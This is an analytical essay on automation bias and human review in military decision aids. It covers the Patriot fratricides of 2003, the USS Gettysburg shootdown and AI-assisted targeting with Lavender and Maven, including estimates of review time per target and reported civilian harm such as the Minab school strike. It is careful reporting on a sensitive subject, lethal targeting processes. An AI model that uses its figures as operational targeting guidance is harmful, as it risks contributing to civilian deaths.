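Aboard the Vincennes, the computer measured the airliner's altitude correctly, but the officers believed one another instead. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot crews twice trusted the machine when it was wrong. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion. Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and had argued against careless use of its automatic mode since 1992.

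### How Patriot classified a track

Patriot's software classifies missiles largely by comparing a track's flight profile with stored criteria for each kind of threat, and it treats a missing IFF reply as a further sign of an enemy, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British Board of Inquiry. One of these threats is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions and so endangers the battery. When a track meets the criteria, the crew see the symbol for that kind of missile on their radar screen.

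In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes the crew's job as adding outside information and context to what the radar supplies. Besides querying the aircraft, the crew can ask battalion headquarters what else is flying, hold fire, or abort a missile already in flight. Hawley writes that in automatic mode, operators have few chances to influence the engagement.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more cluttered airspace, where misidentification is more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. Units began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complicated for people to control step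 by step. Patriot's performance against Iraq's Scud missiles is disputed, but the Army was very confident in the system after the war.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

Accounts of the first shootdown date it to either 22 or 23 March 2003. Both dates are correct, because the missile hit Tornado ZG710 at 23:48 GMT on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait.

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base. Its crew had checked that their IFF switches were set correctly. When the pilot began to descend, the aircraft's flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the battery's screen indicated that such a missile was coming directly at the battery's crew. An IFF query brought no reply, and the rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. Its crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile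 hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

The Board found a long list of contributing factors, and several of them concern what the crew could have checked:

- The stored criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were therefore very broad. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, and had no wider picture of the airspace.
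- The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq.
- The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning.

The transponder had passed its ground check, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. But the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. Neither the Tornado crew nor the battery crew had reason to suspect the equipment they both relied on.

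The Board also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but it did not say how long a delay this would have taken. A crew might have learned more by watching the track than by spending the same time reading an explanation of it.

It is less clear what would have happened if the crew had done nothing. Hawley links both shootdowns to the Army's use of automatic mode, in which the machine would have fired anyway. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile themselves, which suggests approval mode. In that case, doing nothing would probably have saved the Tornado.

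### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March, an American F-16 pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot radar in Iraq after the jet's equipment warned that a radar had locked on to it. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Like the Patriot crew two days earlier, the pilot had a machine's warning of an attack and little time to find out whose equipment had set it off.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired again. Some units therefore left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to "ready". This in effect added an approval step to a system still in veto mode.

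This arrangement led to the second shootdown, on 2 April. As Hawley tells it, electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so a ready launcher would fire at once. The first available launcher fired a PAC-3 missile, whose own seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a Navy F/A-18 flying nearby, killing the pilot.

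(Hawley's earlier reports say that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. His 2017 account is more detailed and describes a track with no missile behind it, which would make the jet a bystander.)

A better rationale for the track would probably not have prevented this launch, because the director was not yet deciding whether the missile was real. He needed to know what his own order would do, and a short status line such as "READY WILL FIRE AUTOMATICALLY" would have shown him.

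An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and called it hindsight. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission, and they did not fire again during the invasion. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request permission, and that luckily no more came.

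The Army later replaced the standby trick with a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Weapon Safe requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track, and that consent has only one meaning, unlike an order to ready the launchers.

### A true rationale for a wrong answer

Suppose Patriot had displayed its reasons for firing on the Tornado. The following text is invented, but it follows the Board's account:

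> Track classified as anti-radiation missile. It is flying towards this battery and descending. Its speed and flight path match the stored profile. It has not answered an IFF query. All classification criteria met. Recommendation: engage.

An average reader takes nine seconds to read these 35 words, which leaves 51 seconds of the minute for checking. The crew could have confirmed the course and the descent from the radar track and sent another IFF query. Every check would have supported the machine's classification, because everything in the rationale was true except the classification itself.

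The IFF query is the most misleading of these checks because it would have repeated a test Patriot had already made. Patriot had counted the Tornado's failure to reply towards its classification, and the Board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. Another query would have gone to the same faulty transponder, and another failure to reply would have looked like confirmation.

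How much a missing reply proves depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. In terms of odds:

> odds of a missile after silence = odds before × (chance that a missile is silent ÷ chance that a friendly aircraft is silent)

A missile carries no transponder, so it never replies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that for every anti-radiation missile aimed at the battery, 500 friendly aircraft make a descent that fits the stored profile. If one friendly aircraft in 1,000 fails to reply, a track that fits the profile and doesn't reply is twice as likely to be a missile as a friendly aircraft. If one in 20 fails to reply, the track is 25 times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile, but the displayed rationale would be the same.

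An aircraft's silence was weaker evidence than usual for this battery, which lacked the Mode 1 codes and so had one fewer way to hear from a friendly aircraft. The criteria were also so broad that many harmless descents might have met them. The rationale above includes neither fact, although both affect how much the crew should have trusted it.

A more useful line would have named the weakest input:

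> The weakest input is the lack of an IFF reply. Mode 1 codes are not loaded here. A friendly aircraft landing at Ali Al Salem with a failed transponder would look the same.

This takes about seven seconds to read and suggests two next steps. The crew could ask the neighbouring battery whether any aircraft were due back, or watch the track for a few more seconds to see whether it levelled off or turned.

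Patriot could easily have generated part of this line, since a computer can detect that it has no codes loaded. The part about Ali Al Salem would have required information about airfields and return routes. The Board found that the people who wrote the return procedures had not taken the Patriot positions into account, so even they may not have noticed the danger.

But while the codes were missing, the line would have applied to every silent track, and crews might soon have stopped reading it. Loading the codes would have been better, although a power failure could have stopped the Tornado from replying in Mode 1 as well. The RAF's proposed remedies also addressed the input. The commander-in-chief of Strike Command asked for an IFF check between every aircraft and a controller after take-off, and for a cockpit warning that covered every way the Tornado's IFF could fail.

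The crew might have fired even with the extra line in front of them. They had learned not to wait, and if the symbol was right, they were the target and waiting could have killed them.

### What the Army taught its crews

In 2004 Hawley received an emailed question from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence. Vane asked how to make operators vigilant at the right time when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train.

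They traced the shootdowns to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Designers had automated functions without working out which tasks this left for operators, or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully correct the problem, and training and procedures did not cover it, so crews could go on believing that Patriot would never confuse an aircraft with a missile.

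Army training and culture reinforced that belief. Hawley summarises the lesson as reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". Crews practised set drills far more than judgement, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills". The British Board described the crews' training in almost the same words as Hawley, and added that they had practised recognising generic threats rather than Iraqi threats or false alarms. But the British and American investigators shared information, so their findings are not fully independent.

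Vane's "one minute of panic" describes a crew trying to work out what is happening. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) explain in *The Human Side of Automation* that this is hard because people who supervise an automatic process lose track of the situation more easily than people who control it themselves, and their skills decay. When the alarm comes, they have to rebuild their picture of the airspace before they can judge any track. If that takes half of the Tornado crew's minute, only 30 seconds remain for the nine-second rationale and all the checking.

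Hawley doesn't conclude that crews should distrust Patriot generally. He wants trust to depend on the situation and to grow with experience of when the system is right. The 11 engagements show why one overall level of trust is a poor guide:

| Patriot's classification | Engagements | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 10 | 9 |
| Anti-radiation missile | 1 | 0 |

Patriot's success against ballistic missiles gave crews little reason to trust it on anti-radiation missiles. The numbers are too small to give reliable error rates. Two mistakes in 11 is 18%, the figure that alarmed the Army, but with a 95% confidence interval, the long-run rate could be from about 2% to 52%. The count also leaves out every friendly aircraft that Patriot tracked without incident.

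Hawley's evidence has limits. He studied two accidents of a kind he had predicted, and he had no comparison group of crews who had learned to be sceptical. He says research can predict what kinds of error will occur but is very weak at predicting when or how often. Later tests support him, however. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, taught operators to query the system's classifications, and put more oversight into the chain of command. But in 2017 Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events did not follow the script. Training had not become substantially longer, and crews still moved on before they were truly proficient.

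He also became more pessimistic about training. After 35 years with Patriot, he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising such a system, because people are bad at staying alert while nothing happens. He argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. If so, showing that crew a rationale changes little, because they lack the knowledge to challenge it.

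### Army and Navy habits

Patriot and Aegis have similar modes, so differences in how the Army and the Navy use them come largely from the organisations. Kahn and colleagues compare the two in the automation bias paper discussed earlier, and argue that doctrine, training and certification can build the bias into an organisation. Before 2003 the Army taught crews to act on the machine's output. The Navy left more to the crew's judgement and put the ship's captain in charge of the decision to fire.

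The accidents reflect these habits. The battery crew that shot down the Tornado were largely cut off from headquarters and could fire on their own authority. On the Vincennes, several people took part in the decision. Each habit might have prevented the other service's accident. The Vincennes crew would have known that Flight 655 was climbing if they had trusted the display without question, and the battery crew might have held fire on the Tornado if they had been used to questioning one another.

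Hawley admires what researchers call high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control facilities, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier deck crews, which stay alert to small signs of trouble. He does not count Patriot units among them. But he also warns against trusting the automation too little, because operators who insist on controlling each engagement could be overwhelmed if many ballistic missiles arrive together.

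The Navy's habits also depend on colleagues having the right information and speaking up in time. In December 2024, that condition was not met on the Gettysburg, a cruiser guarding an aircraft carrier.

### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Navy published its investigation a year later, with many of the conclusions blacked out. (Nobody has shown that a machine's recommendation was involved in the loss of American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026.)

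The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the Truman's strike group. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and a planned ten-day joint exercise had shrunk to two days because a refuelling ship was not available. The Gettysburg took no part in planning that night's air strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Members of its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return.

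The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that, according to a US official, the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

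Meanwhile, the cruiser was losing its ability to tell its own aircraft from missiles. Air Force Times reports that Link 16, the data network connecting the ships and jets, was down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. As the jets returned, the Gettysburg was also recovering a helicopter, which required it to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired. The radar on the E-2D, the carrier's early-warning aircraft, also had problems, and the watch in the combat information centre was changing over.

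The people who took over did not know the IFF was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025). Observers on the Gettysburg also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The returning jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the team mistook them for cruise missiles.

Between 23:25 and 23:26 GMT on 21 December, the Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two jets. The crew of the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the pilot of the second switched on the afterburners and had a hand on the ejection handle when the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

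People elsewhere in the group began to notice the mistake at about 23:25. The strike group's lawyer saw friendly "blue tracks" on a contact previously identified as a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that other calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. The two launches came about a minute apart at most, so an order had to arrive much sooner to stop the second missile.

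The investigators found that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the incident, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They blamed a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. They judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but also found that people at several levels could have prevented it. Hodges had little grasp of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. He left the ship in January 2025, at what The Washington Times describes as the end of a standard two-year tour. The redacted report does not say whether the Navy removed him for cause.

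### Faults nobody passed on

None of these accounts describes Aegis recommending that the captain shoot down a cruise missile. The screens showed "unknown", and people concluded that the object was a cruise missile. The crew relied too much on the system in a less obvious way, by trusting the absence of a friendly symbol. Air Force Times quotes the investigators on the "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. A missing friendly symbol looks the same whether the system is broken or the object is an enemy.

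A rationale built from the ship's displays could have made the mistake more convincing. This invented example contains nothing that the crew would have had reason to doubt:

> The track is unknown. No IFF reply or Link 16 position report has been received from it. It is flying low towards the carrier. Houthi cruise missiles have attacked the group tonight.

The rationale takes about six seconds to read. "No IFF reply received" describes the ship's equipment, and the jet's transponder might have been answering the whole time, but a hurried reader would take the phrase as a fact about the aircraft.

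A line that might have helped is even shorter:

> IFF on this ship has failed repeatedly this month. Missing replies prove nothing. The carrier is still recovering aircraft.

An average reader needs five seconds to read it. An officer could then check the last sentence with one call to the carrier, without having to identify each track.

This warning would have been easier to produce than the one for the Tornado. The Tornado's transponder failed in the air with no warning to its crew, and no software in the Patriot battery could have detected the fault directly. On the Gettysburg, the fault was in the ship's own system. Several watchstanders later told investigators that it had been frequent, but the information had not reached the people on duty. The Aviationist includes the broken IFF and the E-2D's faulty radar in its account, although it writes that no mechanical failures contributed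 to the shootdown.

A display could have passed the warning to the next watch if someone had entered the fault or the software had detected it. The symptoms TWZ lists include old IFF data remaining on the screen and IFF data failing to match the tracks on a shared radar network. Software can detect these by measuring the age of its data and counting mismatches. A missing reply is harder to detect when the software has no independent evidence that an aircraft sent one.

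The Navy found that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis. The investigation's findings about people were harder to address with software. The Washington Times cites "multiple data points" from which the new watch should have recognized that the jets were friendly, even with the IFF out of order, but someone still had to put them together and persuade the captain before he fired.

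## Targeting: seconds per target and thousands of targets

The Patriot and Gettysburg crews had to hurry because they thought something was flying at them. An officer choosing buildings to bomb usually has longer, because the building will still be there tomorrow. The time spent on each building therefore depends mainly on how many other targets are on the list and how many officers share the work, both of which commanders decide.

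The public has learned about this work through Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The evidence is thinner than for the shootdowns. Aegis recorded the second when the captain of the Vincennes turned his key, but neither Israel nor the United States has published how long its officers looked at each target. Most of the numbers below come from journalists, many of whose sources spoke anonymously.

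### Twenty seconds in Gaza

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) gave the first detailed account of an Israeli program of the same name, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants whom the army could kill. The Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call ran the article on 3 April 2024. They had shared officers' accounts of the program with The Guardian, which published its own report.

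According to the article, as Fortune (2024) summarises it, Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The list held up to 37,000 people, with a reported accuracy of 90%. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists. According to the passage Longreads (2024) reprinted, officers did not have to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen somebody or examine the raw intelligence behind the choice.

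In testimony that Common Dreams quotes, an intelligence officer whom the article calls B. said of the review, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," and added that this meant dozens of targets a day. At first, officers checked that the machine was not confusing people. Later they checked only that the target was a man, which they could tell from a voice. If so, they had permission to bomb him, subject to a separate check of the likely harm to bystanders.

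In B.'s account, the reviewer had a name on a list and a voice. A score from 1 to 100 indicates confidence but contains no facts about the person that a reader could check. An officer could presumably have opened the intelligence behind the score, but the reported rules did not require it.

Listening to a voice is a real check because it uses evidence from outside the machine's own statement, but it tests very little. Lavender identified suspects partly by their phones, and the officers said a man might have given his phone to his son. The son would pass the voice check if he was old enough to sound like a man. Suppose 10% of the 37,000 people listed, or 3,700, were mistakes, and the voice was a woman's in a fifth of these cases (an invented share). The check would remove 740 people and leave 2,960 mistakes, lowering the error rate from 10% to about 8%.

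All of these details, including the size of the list, the error rate and the twenty seconds, come from officers whom Abraham did not name. Fortune did not verify their claims. The 90% figure also depends on what the army counted as a correct identification, and a looser definition of a militant would produce a higher figure from the same list.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected most of this in a written response to The Guardian. It said it has no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the "system" as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and said the database gives analysts up-to-date information on members of armed groups and is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It also said its directives require analysts to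 examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions.

In the statement, the IDF also says that after a target is identified, its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and the expected harm to civilians, based on the information commanders have before the strike. It says that it does not strike when that harm would be excessive, and that it reviews a target's surroundings to choose the munition. It defends unguided bombs as standard in developed militaries, and says that aircraft systems calculate the release point and that the clear majority of its munitions are guided.

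The IDF adds that it attacks only military targets, that it treats members of an organised armed group as lawful targets, and that this policy did not change during the war. It accuses Hamas of placing fighters and equipment in homes, hospitals and schools, and says it investigates exceptional incidents. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. A few days after the article appeared, an IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the software again (UPI, 2024).

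Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two sides' accounts and finds them partly consistent, since in both, software pulls together information about people and analysts look at the result. They differ on what the analysts do next. The IDF cites its directives, while B. describes the usual practice. Both can be accurate, because an army can order an independent examination and an officer can still spend twenty seconds on it.

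The IDF's statement gives neither a typical review time nor the share of names that analysts rejected, either of which could have directly disputed the twenty-second figure. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* makes the fair point that outsiders cannot fully test the claims, including +972's, unless the IDF opens its systems to them. From the available evidence, RUSI judges that Israel used these tools more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) finds that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

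### Why twenty seconds

Nobody in this account was under attack while listening to the voice. Checking 37,000 names at twenty seconds each takes 206 hours, so 20 officers working 12 hours a day would finish in less than a day. At ten minutes each, long enough to open some of the intelligence, they would need 26 days. The army would have had to start with a shorter list and add to it over the following weeks.

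The size of the list doesn't fully explain the twenty seconds either. If "dozens" a day means 50, B. spent about 17 minutes a day on these reviews, while a 12-hour shift would allow 14 minutes for each target. B. must have had other duties, but the reported rule seems to matter as much as the workload. If officers did not have to find out why the machine chose a man, they had little reason to spend longer than it took to hear his voice.

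The army wanted many targets. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets inside Gaza by mid-December 2023, including over 3,500 after a truce broke down on 1 December. By then the military was saying publicly that another system, the Gospel, helped it identify fighters and equipment quickly. The Conversation cites a 2023 report in +972 that the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, generated targets "almost automatically", and that a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Such a system produces targets faster without adding people to review them.

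Officers could face a real deadline at the end of the process. According to The Conversation, a third system, Where's Daddy?, followed people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they came home. In an interview with Democracy Now!, Abraham said it was designed to help the army strike them there, at night and with their families. A man who has come home may go out again, so officers have limited time to act on the alert. But they could have decided whether he was a militant at any time before the alert, when they had no such deadline.

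### Maven in the war against Iran

The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that US forces were using the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise targets in Iran, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. So the system, which marks possible targets in video with yellow boxes, was now also recommending a ranked list of places to strike.

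By then the system also included language models. Image recognition can find a truck, but much of what an army knows about a site is in written reports. A language model can summarise those reports and draft a case for ranking one target above another. This makes it easy to attach a written rationale to every target, but the reviewer still has to open the reports to check it.

Katrina Manson, a journalist who published the book *Project Maven* in 2026, has described an operator clicking "accept" with little indication of why the software had made its suggestion. This is a clear example of approval mode, though it is only one account. An operator who already knows a site well may not need the software's reasons, but one who first sees the site on that screen has only the suggestion to go on.

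Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI systems help staff get through vast quantities of information quickly and that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. The reporting doesn't contradict him, but his description could be true even if the officer with final authority has very little time to decide, or nothing to look at except the recommendation. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting might outpace people's ability to check it.

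American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The monthly figure averages about 430 a day. Meanwhile, Maven's reported capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to about 5,000.

These numbers count different things, and people often confuse them. A target is *processed* when software has found it, ranked it or matched it with a weapon, *approved* when somebody with authority agrees to attack it, and *struck* when a weapon hits it. The 5,000 a day must be processed targets, because the same forces struck only 13,000 in a month. Lavender's 37,000 were also processed, since software had marked them. Israel's 22,000 were struck, but many of them had nothing to do with Lavender.

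The number of approved targets would be the most useful of the three figures for judging overreliance, because it would show what share of recommendations people refused. Neither military has published it. If reviewers refused a third of Maven's suggestions, at least some were reading them, but a refusal rate of one in a thousand would mean either that Maven is very accurate or that reviewers were approving its suggestions without checking them.

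### Minutes per target

The time for each review follows from the number of targets and the number of reviewers:

> minutes per target = reviewers × hours worked × 60 ÷ targets

The table assumes that 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift every day and do nothing but review targets, which gives a total of 14,400 minutes a day. It also assumes that one person reviews each target and that every target gets the same amount of time. The figure of 20 is illustrative, not a known staffing level.

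| Targets a day | What the number represents | Minutes each, with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 | Average struck in Iran in the first month | 33 | 18 |
| 1,000 | Struck on the first day; Maven's earlier reported rate | 14.4 | 42 |
| 5,000 | Maven's later reported rate | 2.9 | 209 |

Even at 5,000 targets a day, the 2.9 minutes available for each target is enough for an average reader to get through nearly 700 words, or a full page of reasons, but hardly enough to do anything else. Finding a recent satellite picture and comparing it with the entry on the screen could take all of that time, and phoning the analyst who wrote the entry certainly could. If two people have to look at each target, such as an analyst and a lawyer, each has less than a minute and a half.

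The calculation doesn't prove that the reviews in Iran were hasty. With 2,000 reviewers, 5,000 targets a day would leave almost five hours for each target. A thousand strikes in one day also don't imply a thousand reviews that day, because planners can examine a fixed site weeks before a war. If reviewers saw only the targets near the top of Maven's list, they had more time for each than the last row suggests, but the software alone would have dismissed the rest.

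The table does show that a headquarters can set its own deadline. If it moves from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 with the same staff, it cuts the time for each by four fifths, without any action by Iran. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that militaries were using these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thought leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Former officials said that the software had largely done what its makers programmed it to do, and that the people behind it might be unable to keep up.

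### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* calls it the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children. The Pentagon began an investigation in March. In October 2026, officials said that it had been nearly complete for months, but that advisers to the defence secretary meant to hold back the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said that the investigation was ongoing and that it had no updates. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force it to hand over the report.

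The most detailed account therefore comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, none of whom it named. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays the findings.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The main US intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite pictures show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows a football pitch, painted walls and playground markings. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. In late February the administration ordered an overwhelming air assault, and the urgency left less time to finalise targets.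 The officials also blamed overreliance on AI and cuts to civilian protection teams.

The satellite pictures are the strongest evidence here because anyone can buy them. The rest depends on anonymous officials, although several were describing what investigators had found. The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because an image from about 2019 should show the walls and the pitch. Either the image was older than that, or it showed the school and nobody recognised it.

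Nobody has established that AI chose the school. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting describes AI as part of a targeting process that people ran, and doesn't show that a system independently decided to attack. The public also doesn't know whether Maven ranked the site highly or merely passed on the database entry, what the approving officer saw, or how much time that officer had. The officials quoted in these reports used the word "overreliance", which might mean that planners accepted a ranking without looking at the site, but that is a guess until the Pentagon releases its report.

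A written rationale drawn from the main database would probably have made the target look sound. It would have described an IRGC facility, and a reviewer who checked the database would have found the same description. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had the same problem, since another IFF query would have gone back to the Tornado's dead transponder. A reviewer needed evidence from another source, such as a recent picture or the analysts' notes from 2019. With 14 minutes per target, somebody could have looked up a picture. Displaying the entry's age next to the target would have helped, because a date takes a second to read and suggests what to check. Connecting the two databases would have been better still.

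The review deadline was almost entirely imposed, not required by the target. The compound had been on file for years and would not have moved if the reviewers had taken twice as long. Surprise may be a good reason to hit a thousand targets on the same day, but it doesn't require checking them all that day.

A newer image and a better model might not have caught the mistake. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Vals, an AI evaluation company in San Francisco, tested models from eight companies on hypothetical targeting cases. Many of them marked the Minab school as a military objective, even from satellite images as recent as 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often. Anthropic replied that its rules clearly forbid such uses, and that the tests measured image recognition, not the model's part in any real operation. The second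 point is right, and the tests are not evidence about what happened in February. But they do suggest that a second AI opinion on an image is a poor substitute for a person looking at it.

### Maven in Somalia

A single disaster can't establish whether AI targeting makes strikes more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, tried to get at the question through an older campaign. The Intercept published the study on 18 November 2026 with Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. It compares alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when, by Manson's account, Maven's image recognition arrived at an airbase there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures:

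| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had been as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

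The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), but this is weak evidence that the underlying risk increased. On a standard statistical test, a gap at least this large would occur by chance roughly one time in four if the risk had stayed the same.

The bigger difficulty is that much else changed in 2017. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. Shabibi (2026), in the version of *Maven's dawn* on Airwars'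 own site, notes that the number of strikes Maven's algorithms helped with is still classified, so outsiders can't separate the strikes that used AI from those that didn't.

The Intercept acknowledges most of this and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of cases. Its headline pairs the arrival of AI with the rise in deaths, which encourages a stronger conclusion than the numbers support. The article's other claim, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, is better supported. A large benefit should have had some visible effect on these figures, though looser rules could have hidden a modest one.

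Early Maven was also not very good. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the first algorithms on drone footage from there.

Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when they happen. Palantir did not dispute the counts in the remarks that Bot Mutiny quotes. The article includes no response from the Pentagon.

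### The case for speed

Some targets do disappear. A mobile missile launcher can fire and drive away, and an intelligence report about where a commander is sleeping may be worthless by morning. The first day's strikes on Iran hit the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A planner who wants to hit a man in a particular building has to act while he is inside. In such cases the enemy sets at least part of the deadline, and software that finds the target sooner gives people more time to check it.

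A 2019 raid in Syria shows both the benefit and the danger. American special forces were attacking the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha, and most of their surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. If it had been carrying fighters towards the raid, the warning could have saved American lives. The ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, lost his right arm. He says that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It later opened a second review but never released the results.

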